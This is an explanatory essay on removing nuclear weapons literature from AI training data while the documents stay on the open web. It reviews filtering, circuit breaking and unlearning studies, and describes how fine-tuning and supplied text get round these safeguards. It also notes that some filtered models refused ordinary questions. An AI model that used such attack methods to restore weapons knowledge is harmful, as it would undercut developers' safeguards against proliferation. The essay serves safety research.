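# Removing nuclear weapons literature from AI training data while it stays on the open web

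## Public nuclear weapons literature and the two ways it reaches a model's answer

A large language model learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text copied mostly from the open web. Some of that text concerns nuclear weapons, including histories of the Manhattan Project, declassified laboratory reports, physics textbooks and journal papers. Developers worry that a capable model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and they can respond with data filtering, which removes the relevant documents from the corpus before training. But many models can now search the web. If a developer filters out a report that is still online, the model doesn't learn its contents in training but can still find and read it when a user asks a question.

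In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents on biological research that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The models were largely ignorant of the subject, but they could still use the missing information when given it, for example through a search tool. The experiment did not filter nuclear text, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for it because the field has both a strict secrecy law and a very large open literature.

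### What is public and what stays secret

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes a category of nuclear information secret by default. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* summarises the category in three parts: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. All such information is Restricted Data until officials declassify it or remove it from the category.

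Read literally, that would make most of reactor engineering secret. In practice, officials start from a list of presumptions, which they can depart from in a particular case. The list appears in *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, including those of retired weapons, and so are the details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. Officials presume the opposite for basic science, for civilian power reactors apart from uranium enrichment technology, for the general effects of nuclear weapons, and for the date, place and approximate yield of US tests. General descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are also presumed public, so a single subject can have a public outline and secret working details.

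The documents became public in different ways. Most textbooks and journal papers on nuclear physics, chemistry and materials were never secret. Some of the reactor literature is open because the US government wanted other countries to have it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) mentions the wealth of information that came out of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear energy. Some laboratory reports were never classified, and others were released decades later with passages blacked out. Historians and journalists have added books and articles based on released records and interviews with the people involved.

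Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who chose to work without a security clearance, told D'Agostino (2021) that he was overwhelmed with paperwork for most of his book. He said some records stay secret only because nobody has reviewed them yet. People inside the system are also poor judges of what outsiders already know, and an item can be officially secret and on Wikipedia at the same time. He recalled Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, saying in effect that a secret once released is released forever. A model developer faces roughly that situation, although agencies have at times withdrawn documents from public view.

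A developer who wants to filter nuclear weapons literature can't rely on classification status, because nearly everything in a training corpus is unclassified, or at least published. The developer has to separate public documents that would help a weapon designer from those that would help a reactor engineer or a historian, and the two sets of documents share much of their vocabulary.

### The Nth Country Experiment

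In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, set out to learn how far a capable person could get on the open literature alone. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without any secret information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project's name reflected a worry of the period about the "Nth country", analysts' term for whichever countries would follow France, which had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that obtains and publishes declassified records, has pieced the story together from what the government has released.

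The laboratory instructed the physicists to avoid classified material, but they could read anything in the open literature, use computers and ask for unclassified technical support. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have told them that they were on the right track. They still held security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would legally count as secret as soon as it existed. When they wanted to run a test, according to Nautilus, they described it on paper, and weapon designers whom they never met calculated the result and sent it back.

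If the Nautilus account is right, experts answered some of the physicists' questions, which a library can't do. That help made the experiment a slightly generous test of the open literature, but also a closer parallel to a person using a capable AI model.

They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", in which the weapon detonated only on paper.

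Whether the bomb designed in the Nth Country Experiment would have exploded if built is less clear than popular retellings suggest. Most of the favourable testimony traces back to James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the summary report. He called the experiment a success when introducing the physicists' later briefings, and Dobson remembered decades afterwards that Frank had told him the device would have made an explosion on the order of Hiroshima. A State Department official who had already heard a briefing also called the design workable. But two other Livermore scientists checked the design with computer codes that the physicists did not have and got different numbers. Most of their critique is blacked out, though one surviving passage describes the physicists' confidence in the expected yield as unwarranted. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein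 (2012) concluded from these fragments that "we have no evidence that it was a success", though none that it was a flop either. Frank's statement to the briefings, which the Archive published in 2025, makes success seem slightly more likely, since he had seen the full critique. Outsiders still can't check his judgement because the Department of Energy withholds the technical conclusions.

Nobody built anything, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had support laboratories and a weapon production complex. The experiment therefore did not test whether such a country could obtain nuclear material, which the National Security Archive describes as the most significant barrier to proliferation, or whether it could make the parts and assemble a working device. The choice of physicists also matters. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have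 done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Frank also doubted the common postwar belief that the bomb had a secret which would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would disagree with it too, because understanding is much harder to pass on than a blueprint. Wellerstein made a similar point to D’Agostino by comparing computer viruses with other technologies, which is useful for thinking about AI risk generally. The written code of a virus is already the finished weapon, whereas most technologies need someone with the skill to put written information into practice.

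Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are less sure that this protection will last. They argue that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals may guide less experienced people through work that once required specialists. Their article explores scenarios with a mathematical model and doesn't test any AI system, so it provides little evidence that models can do this.

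The department's reviewers redacted the experiment's entire bibliography, which ran to four pages according to Nautilus, even though the physicists had consulted only unclassified publications. This suggests that the reviewers thought the list was more sensitive than the items on it. The physicists had spent a good deal of their time working out which public documents mattered among the many thousands that didn't. A search-enabled model, which can query the web and read the pages it finds before answering, could do that sort of sifting for its user.

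### Two routes from a document to an answer

The first route is through training, before anyone asks the model a question. A program called a crawler copies pages from websites. The developer's staff clean the copies, throw out duplicates and, if they choose, remove examples containing dangerous knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists such removal among the ordinary uses of data curation. The developer then pretrains the model, which is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, and these numbers make up most of the model's parameters. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what follows, and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been a little better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

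Training on the report slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to words. This change is spread across the parameters, and the finished model does not store the report as a file. If many documents repeat the same fact, their changes reinforce one another, and the model can reproduce the fact without looking anything up. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text, and documents in that set can also change the parameters.

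The second route takes seconds and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It depends on the software around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* GPT-5 from the *system* ChatGPT, which adds components including a chat interface, content processing and web access. When a user of such a system asks about a 1950s weapons programme, the model can write a search query, which the software passes to a search engine. The model picks a promising result from the list that comes back. The software then fetches that page and adds its text to the context, which is the text the model reads as it answers, including the user's messages, earlier replies and retrieved documents. A user who already has the document can upload it instead.

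Some developers separate the two routes by using different crawlers for each. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text and OAI-SearchBot for search results, and a site owner can block the first while allowing the second. Anthropic has separate robots for model development, web search and fetching pages at a user's direction. An archive that hosts old laboratory reports could therefore tell OpenAI not to train on them but still let them appear in OpenAI's search results.

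Deleting a document from the corpus doesn't close the second route, because the original is still on its server, where the search tool looks. A good filter also removes knowledge of only a narrow subject and spares everything else. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in their filtered models' unrelated abilities, and they rightly present this as a strength. But the spared abilities include reading comprehension, arithmetic and general science, which a model needs to make use of a technical document it has never seen. A filter broad enough to stop a model from following such a document would probably have to remove so much physics that few people would want the model.

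Researchers can measure the two routes separately. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, while in an open-book test, the experimenter supplies the relevant passage with the question. If a model fails the closed-book test and passes the open-book test, it lacks the knowledge but can still use it when given the passage.

### Safeguards on each route, and the meaning of uplift

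A data-level safeguard changes what the model learns, and data filtering is the main example. Developers can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they typically leave much of the sorting to a classifier, a model that labels text, here as concerning or benign. A retrieval-level safeguard acts while the model is in use. It may block a search, withhold a page the search finds, or stop an answer before the user sees it. Classifiers can do this work too. In principle, a developer could use the same classifier to remove a report from the training data and later to keep that report out of the model's context.

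The location of a safeguard matters most for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. Whoever runs the model also chooses the software around it, so the developer's checks on searches and answers may be missing. The effects of filtering the training data are in the parameters, so they remain after download, at least until someone fine-tunes the model on the missing text. A developer that keeps its model on its servers can use both kinds of safeguard.

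Either kind is meant to reduce uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares people who have the AI system with people who have a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI. For public nuclear documents, the uplift depends heavily on that baseline. If a model only returns a page that the user would have found with a search engine in ten minutes, the uplift is close to zero, even if the page looks alarming in a transcript. A model that picks the right twenty documents out of thousands, explains them, and identifies the reader's misunderstandings could provide much more uplift, even though every source is public.

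Studies of that kind need human participants and a harmless version of the task, so much of the filtering research uses an easier measure, such as WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions, which experts wrote to be close to the dangerous material but harmless in themselves. A low score is decent evidence that a model lacks the knowledge those questions cover, but much weaker evidence about what a person could do with the model's help, particularly if the model took the test without its search tool.

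## How training data is filtered, and what filtering has been shown to remove

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, started with about 410 million web documents for their biology filter. Running a careful classifier on all of them would have been slow and expensive, so they ran a crude test first and gave the classifier only the documents that failed it.

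### A keyword list and a classifier

The crude test checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pull terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 papers that WMDP had selected as close to dangerous biology. They then dropped any term that was too common in general biology papers. Documents with at least two terms from the list went on to the classifier. The other 92% or so stayed in the corpus without further checks.

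The classifier was a fairly small language model fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but similar knowledge can appear on the web in lectures, articles or exams, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers in those forms. The classifier read long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

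On a varied set of test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually unwanted. Adding the classifier as a second stage spares many of the harmless ones. The strongest filter left the classifier out and deleted everything the list flagged, 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining, but other versions used both stages. Building and running the full two-stage pipeline took 0.83% as much computing as training one model, so the extra computing isn't much of a reason to avoid filtering.

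Deleting so much harmless text also did less damage than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filters remove too little more often than they remove too much.

### Closed-book results

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers also filtered the last 50 billion tokens, which came from a mixture with more scientific text. Because the models were otherwise alike, a difference in their scores is good evidence of the filter's effect.

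Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions. For the first, they removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the second, they measured how probable the model rated each answer by itself, without showing it the options together.

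| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, filtering by keyword list removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. The general scores barely changed. Most of the apparent gain in the lower two rows comes from one reading test, so the gain probably means little.

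The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. The researchers had trained their models only until they reached 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, to save computing for the filtering experiments. The results show that a filter can stop a small model from learning a modest amount of specialist knowledge, but a developer of a much larger model would want more evidence than that.

### Training the knowledge back in

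O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, as anyone who had downloaded them could. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of papers close to dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). Safeguards added to finished models had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering held up more than ten times as long.

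Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Before any tampering, it suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. But when researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The likely reason is that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from new text.

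The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien's team expect the text to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

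The size of this obstacle is unclear for nuclear weapons. Public documents cost little or nothing to obtain, but someone would still have to work out which ones were worth using, and the Livermore physicists spent much of their time doing that.

### Anthropic's filter for all four kinds of weapon

O'Brien's filter covered only biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter for all CBRN weapons together. The researchers scored each document with a classifier and removed those scoring above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They added documents from a larger pool to the filtered set so that both models in each pair trained on the same number of examples.

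Their headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability, as measured with WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Since random guessing gets 25%, the unfiltered model's lead over guessing was only 8.7 points, and the filter removed 2.9 of them:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Correcting for guessing is reasonable, but reporting a 33% reduction makes the effect sound larger than it was. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four, these scores would mean that it knew about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. The published margins of 0.4 points on each score also make the 33% uncertain by about five or six points either way.

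At the threshold that produced this result, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology. They left hostile fine-tuning to later work.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing candidate classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, write some. A version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful examples, and the ordinary model answered chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. The best classifier on these documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, given written instructions about what to flag, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect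 score is 1.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small classifier for the full scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models trained on data filtered in both steps scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than models trained without any filter, whereas the small classifier alone produced the 33% reduction.

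Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is plausible, since Sonnet wrote the test documents and was in effect sorting its own answers to exam questions, while web pages are usually messier. The researchers also suspect that harm is hard to define in written instructions and easier to learn from labelled examples. A high score on the synthetic test set was a poor guide to how the filter would affect a model, which a developer can find out only by training one.

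### Removing passages instead of documents

Filtering whole documents works badly when the unwanted part is small. A 600-page history of the Cold War might have two pages that a developer would rather leave out, and a document filter has to keep them or delete the whole book.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could afford to train would have known too little about anything dangerous to show an effect. They aimed to remove medicine and keep biology. Their classifier looked at the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank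 marker, so the model never saw them.

The blank marker worked better. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it set back the learning of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. These figures measure how well a model predicts medical text, which filtering affects directly, so exam results are a useful second check. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their free answers were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Performance in general science did not drop noticeably, though it dropped slightly in biology, the nearest subject.

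Filtering may leave a model too ignorant to recognise a dangerous question, and so unable to learn to refuse it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with the blank marker learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered models did, and still answered other questions. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Token filtering depends on good labels. Deliberately adding a few errors to the labels made the filter much weaker. Removing far more text could make up for a poor classifier, but the models then lost more of the knowledge the filter was meant to keep.

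### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Every large filter will miss some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the effect of these misses by reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted subject.

When the model trains on a document labelled as unwanted, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can change any parameter. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes much of the unwanted knowledge.

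In a test with stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, Spanish text that nobody had labelled still mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. Those parameters had already begun to handle Spanish, so further Spanish text reinforced them. An ordinary filter has no such protection, and in the same test it lost much of its effect when even a little Spanish got through.

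Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with two ordinary filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For a given level of general knowledge, their method left less biology behind than either filter, though general learning was about 6% slower. Fine-tuning reversed the removal about as easily, restoring the biology after 92 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the biology-only filter and 92 million for the stricter one. The method looks useful for a developer who can't label text reliably, but less useful for one mainly worried about fine-tuning.

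### Suppression during pretraining, and a test on proteins

Two studies from late 2026 address durability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus, then used some of them to counter what the model learned about medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the parameters to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

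Glarou and Jaggi then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering plus suppression. The advantage of adding suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest models to about twentyfold in these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model, and they call these budgets small.

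Filtering stopped working after 0.10 million tokens of further training here, whereas O'Brien's models resisted for about 300 million, but the experiments measured different things. O'Brien's team measured answers to biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. A little training on such papers also teaches a model how they are written, so its predictions may reach the experiment's threshold before it has learned much medicine. The twentyfold ratio is probably more informative than either of the token counts behind it.

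Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing ones much as language models learn to predict words. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. However, further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every size, and cost less than $80 in computing for the largest model.

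The missing protein sequences were public and easy to use, so reversing the filtering took few resources. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Controlling access to the data would be difficult for nuclear documents that anyone can download.

### Did OpenAI's filter do anything?

Developers of large commercial models publish much less about their filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models, the larger with 117 billion parameters. OpenAI filtered their training data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, focusing on hazardous biological knowledge.

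This biology filter may not have weakened gpt-oss much. The larger model beat the average human score of 40% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, it scored at or near the level of the best open-weight models from other developers. The filter may have removed too little text to matter, or the model may have learned enough from what was left.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss does not compare the model with an unfiltered version, so outsiders don't know how it would have scored without the filter. OpenAI also let the model browse the web during several of the biology tests, which could have hidden gaps in its knowledge.

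In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien wrote that his and Anthropic's positive results were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones. The simplest explanation may be that the companies filtered different things to different degrees, but this is difficult to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of O'Brien's study, described the large AI companies as "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

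### The missing nuclear measurement

None of these experiments reports a score for nuclear knowledge. O'Brien's team measured knowledge of biology, and the token-filtering and suppression studies measured knowledge of medicine. Shilov's team removed Spanish and biology, and Maiwald's team removed viral proteins. OpenAI's filter presumably covers some nuclear text, since it is a CBRN filter. But the card's three tracked risk categories are biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement, so tests for these would not show whether the filter had removed any nuclear knowledge.

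Anthropic's experiment comes closest to measuring how much nuclear knowledge filtering removes, because its classifier looked for nuclear content along with other CBRN material. But Chen and colleagues report a single CBRN score, so the 33% does not show how much nuclear knowledge the filter removed. The harmless subjects they tracked most closely were chemistry and biology. AI developers disclose little, so one may have measured the effect on nuclear knowledge privately.

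There is still a decent argument that nuclear filtering would work to some extent. Earlier researchers had found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models less robust, which seems to conflict with the results in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. A model can learn rudeness from almost any text, but a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. Much of what a weapon designer would need is also precise technical knowledge.

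### Why nuclear text may be harder to filter

A nuclear filter would need labelled examples. O'Brien's keyword list and classifier both began with papers that experts had already sorted. The people best placed to sort nuclear documents often hold security clearances, and their choices could themselves be sensitive. A company that asked cleared experts to mark the most useful public documents would be creating a list much like the redacted Livermore bibliography, and might not be free to use that list as it liked. If the company worked from a vaguer description of the subject instead, its filter would delete more harmless text and probably miss more of the text it was meant to remove.

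Nuclear weapons literature is also hard to filter because it shares much of its vocabulary with harmless subjects such as reactor physics. O'Brien's team kept a keyword only if at least 40% of its uses in their labelled papers came from papers close to dangerous biology. Fewer nuclear terms might pass a test like this. A good classifier could use the surrounding text to tell the subjects apart, but some passages would be useful to both a reactor engineer and a weapon designer, and no classifier can separate the two uses.

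The biology and medicine experiments suggest that filtering does the most damage to subjects close to the one being removed. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most, and Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medicine harmed biology more than general knowledge. For a nuclear filter, the closest subjects would be nuclear physics and reactor engineering. A general test could easily miss damage there because few of its questions would cover either subject. A developer would need to test these subjects separately, preferably with questions from people who use them at work.

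Nuclear information also appears in fragments, in biographies, news stories and court records that are mostly about something else. Models can learn from even small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Token filtering seems well suited to this problem because it could cut a technical paragraph from a memoir and leave the rest. Experts might not need to label every word, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. Another complication is that O'Brien's team filtered an English corpus, while some of the nuclear literature is in other languages.

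A capable model might also work out what the filter had removed. Facts about a particular virus usually have to come from a documented experiment, but more of nuclear weapons physics follows from general principles, which a sensible filter would leave in the data. A model that has learned physics, mathematics and programming from a filtered corpus would start with much the same knowledge as the Livermore physicists, who produced a complete design on paper, though not necessarily one that would work.

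Evidence on whether models can learn a subject despite filtering is limited and mixed. Rathi and Radford, and Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. In Maiwald's protein models, removing one group of viruses from the training data mostly affected performance on that group, and the models did not reconstruct the missing information from data on other groups. But when Maiwald's team fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, it recovered part of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

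All these models were small, and none could reason about a physics problem for an hour. Filtering out nuclear weapons literature would probably work best for facts that someone had to measure or find by trial and error, and worst for anything a good physicist could derive from a textbook.

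## What a filtered model can do once it reads the missing documents

Facts that someone had to measure may be the best targets for a filter, but they are also the easiest for a model to recover by searching. A measured value fits on one line, and a model that finds the page doesn't need to have learned the value in training. How much the filter still limits the model then depends on what else the model must know to use the page.

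### How removed knowledge returns through the context

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) examines unlearning, which refers to techniques for removing a subject from a model that has already learned it. Unlearning can at best produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the relevant text. A perfect data filter would produce the same model, so the paper's argument also applies to filtering.

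The argument relies on in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to pick up a new concept or task from the text in front of it while its parameters stay the same. Write U for a model trained on everything, and F for an otherwise identical model that never saw one subject. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can supply a context for which

F(context + question) ≈ U(question)

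A filtered model gives about the same answers as an unfiltered one, as long as it reads the right text first. Even if the model's parameters contain nothing about the subject, filtering may have little effect on what the model does for a user after it reads that text.

They give the example of a model whose concept of a tiger is a big, striped cat. A developer can remove "tiger" but has to leave "big" and "striped", because the model needs them to understand zebras. A user can then restore the concept by describing a big, striped cat. The developer could prevent this by removing "big" and "striped" too, but the model would then understand zebras less well.

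A real document usually supplies more than a definition. Suppose a developer filters out everything about marmalade but keeps the rest of the literature on food. The model doesn't recognise the word, so a user pastes in an old recipe. One step is to tie the orange pips in a muslin bag and boil them with the fruit, but the recipe gives no reason. The model can explain the step because it has learned from jam recipes that pips release pectin, which makes jam set. It can also suggest what went wrong if the user's marmalade stays runny. The developer could have prevented this by filtering out jam as well, but jam is a bigger subject and people have good reasons to ask about it. The same is true of reactor physics and ordinary engineering, which a model could use to interpret a nuclear weapons document.

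The argument holds only if enough related knowledge remains in the model. A model that had never seen any recipe would do much worse with the marmalade. Shumailov and colleagues did not run an experiment, so they do not estimate how close the two sides of the formula are. The two sides are probably very close when the pasted paragraph contains the answer to the question, but they could be far apart for a project that takes weeks.

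More than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, including Shumailov, reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper et al., 2024). They argue that removing data makes an output less likely but can't guarantee that the model won't produce it. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed images, but it could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those images were people's own photographs of him.

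They also describe a user who already has a technical recipe from somewhere else and asks a model to explain the parts he doesn't understand. This is close to the nuclear case. The model may never have seen the recipe, and its explanation might contain nothing secret, but the explanation could be what the user was missing.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge from a model must also filter the model's inputs and outputs to keep that knowledge from coming back. They expect those filters to be imperfect too. A refusal can also reveal to a malicious user which recipe is worth having. The officials who redacted the Livermore physicists' bibliography of public documents may have had a similar worry.

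### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on the models they had trained without biology documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the papers selected for WMDP as close to dangerous biology. Each model answered the questions both closed-book and open-book.

The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version. The filter had removed facts about biology, but the models could still find a fact in a paragraph and match it to one of four options. The models were fairly small and lacked the usual chatbot training, so a large commercial model would probably do even better.

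This is good evidence that a filter doesn't stop a model from reading. How much more it shows depends on how hard the questions were, which is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. But they instructed Claude to write challenging questions for a PhD-level open-book exam, which would require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If Claude mostly wrote trivial questions, the test measured little beyond reading comprehension, but if it mostly wrote hard ones, the filtered models must have kept much of the background knowledge that a biologist would use.

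Trivial questions would also hide any disadvantage that the filtered models still had. One way to express that disadvantage is as the share of the filter's effect that survives when both models have the documents:

share surviving = (unfiltered open-book score − filtered open-book score) / (unfiltered closed-book score − filtered closed-book score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unfiltered model scores 60% without documents and 90% with them, while the filtered model scores 40% and 85%. The documents shrink the gap from 20 points to 5, so a quarter of the filter's effect remains. But if the passage states the answer, both models score close to 100% and the remaining share falls to about zero, however little the filtered model learned about the subject in training. More of the filter's effect might remain on a harder open-book test.

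### Circuit breaking and the attack that nothing survived

O'Brien and colleagues gave the same test to models with circuit breaking. As a model reads, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Circuit breaking adds a small number of parameters to several layers and trains them to leave the activations unchanged when the text is harmless, but to make them point at right angles to their original direction when the text concerns the unwanted subject, so that later layers can't use them.

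Circuit breaking should disrupt the model in the same way whether it is reading a paper fetched by a search tool or a question about the paper's subject. In the open-book test, models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did resist giving correct answers, even when the text they were given contained the answer. The two methods complement each other well here because filtering removes the stored knowledge and circuit breaking interferes with reading.

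The researchers also tried circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations in ways chosen to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist. This performed about as well overall as ordinary circuit breaking. Adding either version to a filtered model also made some other methods of drawing out the unwanted knowledge less effective.

However, none of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the relevant text, probably because each method fails against half of this attack. Circuit breaking had stopped the models from using the text, but it wears off quickly under further training, even on Wikipedia articles. Without it, a filtered model can use the text it is given. The filter's resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is then much less useful, because the attacker no longer needs the model to learn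 the subject.

This attack requires access to the parameters, so it is mainly a problem for open-weight models. Users can't normally retrain a model that runs on its developer's servers, so circuit breaking might last there.

Circuit breaking would hinder people with good reasons to ask, because a model that can't follow a paper on a dangerous subject is not much use to an inspector or a historian who wants a summary. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering alone gives more flexibility to a company that controls access to its model. The company could connect the filtered model to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. This seems sensible for material the company can keep private, but it would do less for nuclear weapons literature, because any user can download many of the documents and paste them in.

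Circuit breaking for nuclear weapons would also need examples of text to disrupt and text to leave alone, and weapon physics is as hard to separate from reactor physics after training as before.

### What a short passage leaves out

In the open-book test, each model received a short passage that contained the answer. The models could not have handled much longer passages, since they had trained on at most 2,048 tokens of text at a time, roughly 1,500 words. A person with a serious technical project would need a model to find the right documents, judge which are reliable, and combine them. A filtered model might lack background knowledge that helps with all three tasks.

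Searching is probably the filtered model's smallest problem. A model that never learned a field's specialist terms may start with vague queries, but the pages it finds will contain better terms, which it can use in the next search.

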